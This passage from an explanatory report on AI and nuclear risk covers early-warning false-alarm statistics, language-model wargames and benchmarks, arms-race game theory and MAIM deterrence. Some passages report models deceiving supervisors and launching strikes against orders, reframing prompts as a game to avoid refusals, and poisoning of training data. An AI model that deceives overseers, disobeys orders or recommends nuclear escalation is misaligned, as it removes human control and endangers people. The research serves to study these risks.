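Improving the detector to catch 99.9% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change the chance of attack after an alarm, which would stay at about 1% on an ordinary day and 91% in the crisis. If the improvement came from making the detector more sensitive, and false alarms became ten times as frequent, the figure for the crisis would fall to 50%. Governments may still want the extra sensitivity. Su and colleagues point out that states also fear false negatives, such as missing a fast or stealthy attack, and that this fear could drive them to adopt more AI.

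Reducing false alarms would help more, but it's hard to show that a system rarely produces them. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000, its owners would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. Even that record might not predict how the system would perform in a crisis, when the rival would be moving launchers, jamming radars and perhaps firing conventional missiles. If those conditions made false alarms ten times as frequent, the chance that an alarm signaled a real attack would again be 50%, but leaders who relied on the peacetime record would think it was 91%.

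Scarce data makes the detection rate uncertain too. Developers can train software to recognize rockets using data from real space launches and missile tests, but they have to use simulations to train it to recognize a large nuclear attack. If the test cases come from the same simulator, a score of 99% mainly shows that the software has learned the simulator's patterns. A program that would have failed in 1983 would get the same high score if the simulator left out sunlight on high clouds. Su and colleagues add that a rival could corrupt the training data, and the resulting errors could be hard to notice because the software is opaque.

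A second detector helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. When both then raise the alarm on an ordinary day, the chance of attack rises from 1% to 99%. But if one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also occurs on the second, the chance is only about 9%. Making either detector better at spotting real missiles would barely change that figure, because the shared false alarms would remain.

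AI could make shared mistakes more common. A satellite and a radar work on different physical principles, so the same cloud is unlikely to fool both. If developers train the software for both on the same simulated attacks, or use one program to combine their data, a single flaw could affect the whole warning system. A similar failure happened without machine learning in 1979, when several headquarters all displayed a training exercise as a real attack.

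Conventional attacks can also remove the independent check. If A destroys several of B's radars to help its own aircraft, B may have to judge a satellite warning without them, during a war that has already raised its estimate of p. The attack therefore also makes B's next false alarm more dangerous.

### AI in nuclear command and control in 2026

Nuclear command and control covers the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a government uses to receive nuclear warnings and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Countries define it differently, and most keep the details secret. Su and colleagues note that the Chinese term refers mainly to software, while the American term covers a much wider set of equipment, so a statement about "AI in nuclear command" may mean different things in China and the United States.

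The United States has said the most. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. This seems to conflict with Scharre and Depp, who told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI had a low priority at the Pentagon. They could both be right, because the command also does planning and intelligence work, and it can use AI there without using it to warn the president of incoming missiles.

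China is building a network of radars and satellites that could give it earlier warning of an attack. In 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of its missile force, said China could retaliate within minutes, before enemy warheads landed. The US government also thinks China may be moving towards launch on warning. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and these early-warning efforts as of October 2025. But if China comes to rely on quick retaliation, a false alarm will matter more than it did when China planned to absorb an attack first.

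Russia's best-known projects in this area are Perimeter and Poseidon. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found Russian experts broadly agree that people should remain central to nuclear use. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, says the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to put AI into nuclear command. That may be true, but there is little public evidence about China and Russia.

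India has reportedly discussed buying long-range warning radar from Russia. It now keeps some of its missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews attach warheads in advance and launch faster. Public discussion of AI in India's nuclear forces comes mostly from retired officers and academics. Su and colleagues suggest that the 30 to 45 seconds available at Nur Khan give Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI, but they are inferring its motives and don't show that it uses AI this way. Even less is public about Israel and North Korea. Britain and France have committed to human control, but their commitments still allow them to use AI for analysis.

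A country's launch procedures may matter more than how much AI it has. The United States and Russia keep some missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning. SIPRI notes that France has no launch-on-warning policy, and that China and India usually store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime. These practices would leave more time to discover that an alarm was false. The American, French and Russian leaders can order a nuclear strike alone, whereas China may require a group decision. A group decision gives more people the chance to object, although they may all be relying on the same display.

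### Whether AI could catch false alarms

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that it is "profoundly wrong" to call for no AI anywhere in nuclear command. He expects AI to be very useful for early warning but wants to keep it out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders who gain a few minutes from faster analysis are more likely to reason carefully than to react on instinct. He also warns that officers who distrust a reliable program may fail to recognize false alarms it could have helped them catch.

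A program could check the warning system's reports. In 1983, software with data on the position of the sun and the clouds might have flagged the satellite reports as doubtful. In 1979, an automatic comparison of the display with the sensor readings would have been enough to expose the false alarm, without machine learning.

Suppose the checking program is added to the illustrative detector, and that it rejects 90% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 1% of real ones. False alarms would reach the country's leaders about once every 270 years instead of once every 27, but the share of attacks that the system missed would rise from 1% to about 2%. A state with secure submarines might accept that increase more easily than one that feared losing everything in the first strike.

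However, the false alarms that got through would be more convincing. In the crisis, an alarm that had passed the check would mean a 99% chance of attack instead of 91%. That would be correct if the program worked as well in a crisis as it had in testing. If it worked less well, the true chance would be lower than 99%, and leaders would trust the alarm too much.

Leaders also might not get the extra minutes. A government might use faster analysis to plan a faster response, or its rival might deploy missiles that arrive sooner. The Arms Control Association fears that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative ways to end a crisis.

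SIPRI's study finds that decision-support systems affect nuclear risk more by weakening the conditions in which people can exercise judgement than by removing people from the process. By that standard, a checking program is most useful if it gives officers a specific reason to doubt an alarm and lets them look into it. Officers would still need to see each sensor's readings separately, because a single combined score could hide the kind of disagreement that exposed the error in 1979.

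## What simulations show about AI advice in a crisis

Warning software helps a leader work out whether an attack is under way. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply, could also suggest how to respond. Researchers can't easily test whether such advice would push leaders towards war, because nuclear crises are rare and nobody can run one as an experiment. Most have instead put models in charge of fictional countries and recorded what the models chose.

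Press reports on these experiments often fail to distinguish between nuclear signalling, threats and use. A government signals when it draws attention to its nuclear weapons, for example by moving them closer to the front. It threatens when it tells an opponent to back down or face a nuclear attack. Use means attacking with a nuclear weapon. Since 1945, governments have often signalled and sometimes threatened, but none has used a nuclear weapon in war. A model that signals in every crisis is therefore much closer to how governments have behaved than one that attacks in every crisis.

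### Experiments before 2026

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In each simulation, one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 days. Each nation could take up to three actions a day from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident.

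Rivera and colleagues scored the actions by severity and compared five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated in some way, often suddenly, and most did so even when nothing had happened at the start. Nuclear attacks were rare. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. With eight nations, a simulation could include 336 actions, so even a very unusual choice had many chances to appear.

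That experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison by giving language models and human experts the same Taiwan wargame scenario, which had no nuclear options. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions. Whether the models were more aggressive than the experts depended on the model and how the scenario was set up. The models also played much the same way whether they were told to represent pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, which makes them poor stand-ins for real officials.

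The result was mixed, though later papers sometimes say flatly that models are more aggressive than people. The models tested are now several generations old. The study remains the most useful comparison with experts, but the experts and the models played separately, so it doesn't show what experts would do with a model's advice.

Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some models deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Disobedience matters most when a model can act on its own. A model that only gives advice can't launch a strike, but it could still mislead the person it advises.

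### The two 95% figures

The most widely reported study comes from King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nine games had no deadline in the scenario, while twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns.

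At least one side used nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did so in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Payne separately reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95% of games, but that figure seems to include every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards. Two of the higher actions are threats, one to destroy major cities and one described as a final warning, so a game could count as nuclear use even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon.

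The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts as two).

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the game's accident rule raised both choices to all-out war.

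Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves.

### How the rules encouraged escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to whichever side chose the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Accidents, which always made an action more severe, occurred in 86% of games. The instructions also gave the models strong reasons to attack. In the first-strike scenario, for example, both leaders read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant total destruction. A human player who took those instructions seriously might have escalated too.

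Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in only one of its six appearances without a deadline, but in all eight with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the one about a first strike.

The rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, since all three played under the same rules and behaved differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. Payne concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about all the patterns he describes. An article in War on the Rocks argues more broadly that such games may reveal something about the psychology of machines but reveal little about nuclear conflicts in which people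 remain in control.

### Threats and use in the CSIS benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models with many short questions instead of long games. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, includes Atalan, who doubts the more extreme AI scenarios. It wrote 151 test scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five answers: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

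These results are easier to interpret than Payne's because threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them are separate answers. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that AI advisers that suggest threats so readily could make them seem normal.

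The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Restraint in a crisis also did not extend to other subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" most often (58%) but declined to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers.

The models' advice varied widely depending on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. The gap may reflect bias or real differences in nuclear policy, since some states openly threaten early nuclear use. An earlier benchmark, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, found more escalatory advice for the United States, Britain and France than for China. It tested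 older models on foreign policy more generally, so the results don't directly conflict. But a model's apparent bias towards a country in one test may not predict its advice in another.

### A game that a nuclear strike always wins

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a board game about a resource called oranium. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the opponent and win the game with no chance of retaliation. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied how well the country was doing and wrote the prompt in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination, for a total of 3,240.

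In one version, the country was already winning easily and didn't need to launch. With an English prompt, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in every run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. But when the country was losing badly and only a launch could win the game, Opus launched in 90% of runs.

This game tests whether a model will consider harmful consequences that the rules leave out. In one response, GPT-5.2 wrote that the game did not model any harm from launching, and then launched. That is a reasonable way to play a board game, but it would be a serious fault in an adviser to a real government. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented it as a game. The launch rates therefore show what models do when the question is worded in a way that avoids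 refusals.

### One model in three experiments

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Decision | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One answer from a list of five | Under 2% of answers about escalation |
| Payne, no deadline | Many turns against another model | 1 of 6 appearances, possibly counting threats |
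| Payne, with a deadline | Many turns against another model | 8 of 8 appearances, possibly counting threats |
| Touchent | One final move in a game that a launch always wins | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |

Part of the gap comes from measuring nuclear use per game rather than per decision. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. That is still well below 95%, so the rules, the scenarios and the models' reactions to each other probably account for much of the rest.

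These experiments show that GPT-5.2's restraint depends heavily on the situation, so good results on one test are weak evidence that a model is safe to use in a different situation. They do not support a single estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear attack.

### Possible causes of the escalation

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. Prompts clearly have some effect, but its size varies. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the share of nuclear answers rose significantly for only three of the eight models, by about 4 to 8 percentage points.

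An instruction that seems harmless can have a large effect. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its thinking in English, the model's launch rate in the easy-win scenario rose from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English. A headquarters that changes one line of an AI adviser's instructions after testing it might need to test it again.

Payne also gave his models personalities to play. The briefing described the leader of one state as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so Gemini may partly have been repeating its briefing when it described its own unpredictability as a tool. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept much the same style. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out some effect.

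The list of actions that models can choose from may also affect the results, as Drinkall conceded about the targeting benchmark. Jensen and colleagues checked for a similar problem by adding "none of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an existing option, often with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The original list therefore seems reasonable for a survey, but it leaves out steps that governments use to buy time, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information.

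A model also has nothing to lose from its choices in a simulation, whereas a human leader in a crisis may think of family, voters or a place in history. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar, suggests in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* that models may not understand stakes as people do. Human wargamers don't face real consequences either, but they know what death and grief are. Having nothing to lose could plausibly explain why models escalate, but not why some are much more restrained than others, since it is true of all of them.

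Training texts may explain some of the differences. Payne suggests that models may have learned to treat small nuclear weapons as usable from the writing of Cold War strategists, who discussed them as practical tools. Touchent offers indirect evidence that language matters. When he kept the English prompt but told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to think in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. He points to Japan's memory of the atomic bombings and to films and comics, such as *Godzilla* and *Barefoot Gen*, that dwell on the harm done by nuclear weapons.

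The models' written reasoning gives this idea only partial support. Claude mentioned moral duty and civilian deaths more often in Japanese, but across 8,646 responses from all the models, the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check which texts a model learned from. To test the idea properly, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one without war fiction or nuclear strategy in its training data, and compare their choices.

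### Advice is different from a decision

In nearly all these experiments, the model's choice was final, but people could reject a real adviser's recommendations. The effect of the advice on their decisions would depend on how it differed from what they would have done anyway and how often they followed it.

An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose officers working alone would recommend a nuclear threat in 5% of crises, and a model recommends one in 20%. If the officers adopt the model's answer in 30% of crises and otherwise keep their own, their rate rises to 9.5%. If the model instead recommended threats in only 2% of crises, adopting its answer equally often would lower their rate to 4.1%. An AI adviser could therefore make a government more cautious. None of the three 2026 experiments had a human comparison group, so they can't show which case is closer to reality.

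Officers may also follow some kinds of advice more readily than others. They might accept a suggestion to wait but question one to threaten a nuclear attack, or a hawkish officer might do the reverse. Officers can more easily pick the advice they prefer if a model's answers are inconsistent. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The officer could then show the commander only that answer.

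There is much less evidence about how people respond to AI advice than about what models choose when they play alone. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on identifying aircraft, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much. On a similar task, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged better than the general public when to trust an algorithm. That is encouraging, but an aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so an officer who trusts a wrong answer can learn from the mistake. Advice about making a threat is harder to learn from, because nobody can check whether the threat would have ended the crisis.

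The CSIS crisis games of 2023 had experienced human players but did not test the effect of AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real working conditions because it uses a detailed replica of a decision-support system for targeting, but choosing a target is a different task from deciding whether to start or widen a war. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, note that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but say its effect on human decisions is unexplored.

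Language models may be more persuasive than the simpler systems in the aircraft experiments because they produce fluent explanations. This makes it easier to mistake their output for careful judgment, as Erskine and Miller fear leaders will. A model that gives three plausible reasons for calling something a threat might persuade an officer who would have questioned a score with no explanation. However, written reasons also let a sceptical officer check specific claims, such as where the enemy's forces are, and find errors.

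Models can influence officers without advising them. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO wargame in the Arctic that tested whether an AI could play Russia realistically while staying within limits on escalation. Such tools could give officers more practice at lower cost. But if the AI opponent escalates more than real Russian leaders would, officers may learn to expect an attack after every warning sign and take that expectation into a real crisis.

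### What a convincing experiment would need

The most important requirement is a human control group. Researchers could randomly assign experienced officers and civilian officials to teams that work through the same crisis. Some teams would get no extra advice, some would get advice from an AI, and some would get the same text but believe that a human analyst wrote it. Comparing the last two groups would show whether people follow advice because it is good or because it comes from a machine.

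Researchers should test a current model, set up as an armed force would use it, with the same documents, instructions and limits. Newer models have already surpassed those in the 2026 experiments, and a military version might behave differently from the public one. Researchers should also test several wordings of the same crisis scenario, since one harmless-looking sentence more than doubled the launch rate in Touchent's game. They should record signalling, threats and weapon use separately.

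The experiment should also use realistic staff procedures. In a real headquarters, planners prepare several courses of action, lawyers and intelligence officers comment on them, and a commander asks questions before making a recommendation to political leaders. These stages could catch a reckless suggestion, but they could also spread it if the planners, lawyers and intelligence officers all consulted the same model and mistook its repeated answer for independent agreement. The experiment should include choices that most of the simulations lack, such as waiting for better information or calling the opponent.

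The number of teams needed would be a serious obstacle. If AI advice raised the share of teams recommending a nuclear threat from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 teams with the advice and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical formula. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in all. If they had split them evenly between two such groups, they could have reliably detected only an increase from 10% to more than 40%.

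Researchers could reduce the number of teams they need by having each team rate every option, which gives more information than a single yes or no about a nuclear threat. They could also ask each team for a recommendation before and after it sees the AI's advice, although some teams might stick to their first answer to appear consistent. The cheapest source of data is probably the exercises armed forces already run. If organisers randomly gave AI advice to half the teams in each exercise, they could build a large enough sample over several years, provided they kept the scenarios comparable and recorded each change of model.

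## From military competition to preventive war and loss of control

Experiments with hundreds of teams would take years, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may deploy AI advisers and weapons without waiting for the results. Such competition could lead to a wider war or a loss of control even if no warning system gave a false alarm. A state might attack a rival's AI programme to stop it from succeeding, or a large automated force might start taking orders from the wrong source.

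### Why rivals race when both would prefer restraint

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the incentives in the race to build AGI in a payoff table, which also fits a race to field autonomous forces. Two states, A and B, each choose to race or hold back. Higher scores are better, and only their ranking matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 each | A 0, B 4 |
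| A races | A 4, B 0 | 2 each |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that when two states rush, each is more likely to suffer a catastrophe, so they lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. That makes the race a worse result but doesn't remove the incentive to race, because 1 is still better than 0.

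The incentive does change if racing alone is dangerous too. A state that fields a badly tested force could lose control of it even with no rival close behind. Suppose this lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, while a mutual race still scores 1. Both states now do best by holding back together, and each will race only if it fears that the other is racing. If A puts the chance that the other is racing at q, its expected score is 3(1 − q) for holding back and 2(1 − q) + q for racing. Holding back is better as long as q is below one half. Two governments that sincerely want restraint can still end up racing if each thinks the other probably isn't sincere.

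Arms control can keep q low by letting each side check what the other is doing. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No such instrument exists for software. Even if an inspector could confirm that B's drones need a person's approval to fire, B could remove that requirement with an update the next day.

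### What a race does to testing and human control

If AI development runs twice as fast, engineers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about safety research, and add that finding a danger does little good if nobody can stop the work. Suppose a navy's testers discover that its patrol boats misidentify fishing vessels. If no rival is at sea, the navy can keep the boats in harbour until engineers fix the fault. If a rival's boats are already in the strait, the navy may send its own anyway.

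Civilian research can make this worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, and that armed forces may deploy this work without rigorous validation. Civilian researchers often don't know about the military use of their work, so they can't warn anyone about its limits.

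Competition also pushes people out of decisions. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging the US Congress to require human involvement in lethal engagements, accepts that autonomy is valuable when there is a lot of data, decisions must be fast or the enemy is jamming communications. But it argues that in these conditions current AI is most fragile, operators are most prone to automation bias, and no person can act as a fail-safe. An army that insists on human approval loses the use of a drone when an enemy jams the drone's data link, which puts it at a disadvantage against an army that doesn't.

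In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) writes that matching a rival's automation can become a "forced move". That may be too strong as a general rule, because a country can answer drone swarms with nets, jammers or more artillery without automating its own command. The pressure to automate is greatest where the only effective answer is a faster decision, as in cyber defence.

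### How a defeat or an incident could speed the race

Suppose B's automated drones destroy one of A's brigades in a border war. A's leaders now have evidence that B is racing, which raises q, and they have seen the harm that holding back can do. Officers who want another year of tests have to explain why more soldiers should die in the meantime. The direct harm is tactical, but the defeat could lead A to automate forces that later cause a much larger war.

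There is little direct evidence that a defeat has done this with AI, but older cases make it plausible. After watching the United States defeat Iraq in 1991, China rewrote its military strategy in 1993 to prepare for high-technology wars. After the Belgrade embassy bombing of May 1999, it reportedly began an advanced weapons programme called 995, after the year and month of the attack. China had not lost a battle in either case, but it had seen how far behind it was.

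An incident can also slow a race. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The crisis had frightened both governments, while the embassy bombing humiliated only one. An accident with autonomous weapons might similarly encourage restraint if both sides came close to disaster, or a race if it mainly exposed one side's weakness, though these are too few cases to establish a rule.

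### Why a state might attack an AI programme

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The state need not think that an attack on it is imminent, unlike one that feels pressure to strike first in a nuclear crisis. AI could provide the motive if a government believed that a rival was about to gain a permanent lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is especially likely if the rival can't credibly promise not to use its lead to dominate others.

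They doubt that such a lead is as easy to get as many people assume. A state with thirtieth-generation AI might be able to dominate one with fifteenth-generation AI, but perhaps not one with twenty-ninth-generation AI. States that fall behind could also steal the leader's models, since AI companies can't currently keep out the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. These are good reasons to think that a preventive attack would often be a mistake, but a state could still launch one if it believed that its rival would gain such a lead.

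The attacker's decision depends heavily on how much it thinks is at stake. In an invented example, B rates the harm of losing its independence at 100 and the harm from attacking A's programme at 20. If an attack would certainly stop the programme, B gains on average by attacking if it thinks it otherwise has more than a 20% chance of losing its independence. If the attack has only a one-in-four chance of working, that threshold rises to 80%. But if B rates the loss at 1,000, the threshold for the same unreliable attack falls to 8%. Leaders who think that everything is at stake may therefore attack on weak evidence, even when the attack will probably fail.

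### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to turn this temptation into a form of deterrence. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field) should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that expectation should discourage it from trying.

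The proposal combines a prediction with advice. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would therefore sabotage the American project, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The advice is that the two countries should advance slowly and safely together while each remains able to disrupt the other.

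Sabotage would begin with covert operations and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other after being attacked. But MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished, not to retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

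For MAIM to be stable, each side needs to see enough of the other's progress and have enough ability to sabotage it, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds other conditions from deterrence theory, including a red line that both sides understand and a threat that outweighs the possible gain. MIRI agrees that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but thinks MAIM doesn't meet several of these conditions.

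#### Seeing a rival's progress

Satellites can find large data centres, and spies can follow shipments of chips. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. The United States could miss a breakthrough of that kind. It could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. Spying might add to the tension, because an agent checking on a project looks the same as one stealing from it.

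Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections, which would make mistakes less likely. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, so it can't use that threat to obtain the inspections it would need to detect one.

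#### Agreeing on a threshold

The main red line Hendrycks has suggested is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that AI's share of research will probably grow gradually, so a rival could keep advancing with no obvious moment when it crosses the line. The line is also close to the danger, because other states might not have time to respond if automated research produced superintelligence within days or weeks.

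Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, but two governments could look at the same laboratory and disagree in good faith about how much of its research is automated.

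#### Keeping sabotage limited

Sabotage has to do enough damage to stop a project without starting a war. MIRI doubts this is possible, since developers who discover interference can restore an earlier copy of their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

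Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, has a similar doubt about larger attacks. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more fragile than Mazarr suggests. Frontier AI depends on very large data centres, which are hard to put underground because they produce so much heat, and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

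The two sides may be describing different amounts of force. A small attack would probably delay a programme, while a much larger one might stop it but would be hard to distinguish from the start of a war. MIRI concludes that if limited sabotage only delays a project, the threat has to include attacks on other targets, which makes the arrangement much more dangerous.

#### Other ways to deter a race

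Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and protect society against attacks and accidents involving AI. Each country could spread out, hide and defend its data centres until a first strike was hopeless. Mazarr argues that this is closer to what kept the nuclear peace, namely each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate.

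Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, so no state would face a single moment of defeat. In that case, well-protected data centres would remove the temptation to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could produce a sudden leap, and warn that rivals might see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. If they are right about the leap, a rival that sees data centres being fortified may decide that it has to attack before the defences are finished.

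MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in one place. Other states could detect these activities more easily and would have longer to react, but the world would have to wait for some of AI's benefits.

MAIM seems more convincing as a description of a danger than as a solution to it. Nobody has shown that the threats would be both effective and limited, and a bad estimate of a rival's progress could start the war the proposal is meant to prevent. The danger is still mostly a forecast. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing now behaves as if a decisive moment were near. The first state to do so may not be one of the leaders in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. If Russia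 attacked American or Chinese data centres, the war could quickly turn nuclear.

### How automation concentrates command

A state that wins the race would face a danger inside its own armed forces. In an ordinary army, a general's order passes through many officers, who each break it into smaller orders for the people below. Torges points out that these people nearly always obey, but can question an order that makes no sense, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly illegal, so a corrupt order doesn't automatically spread through the whole force.

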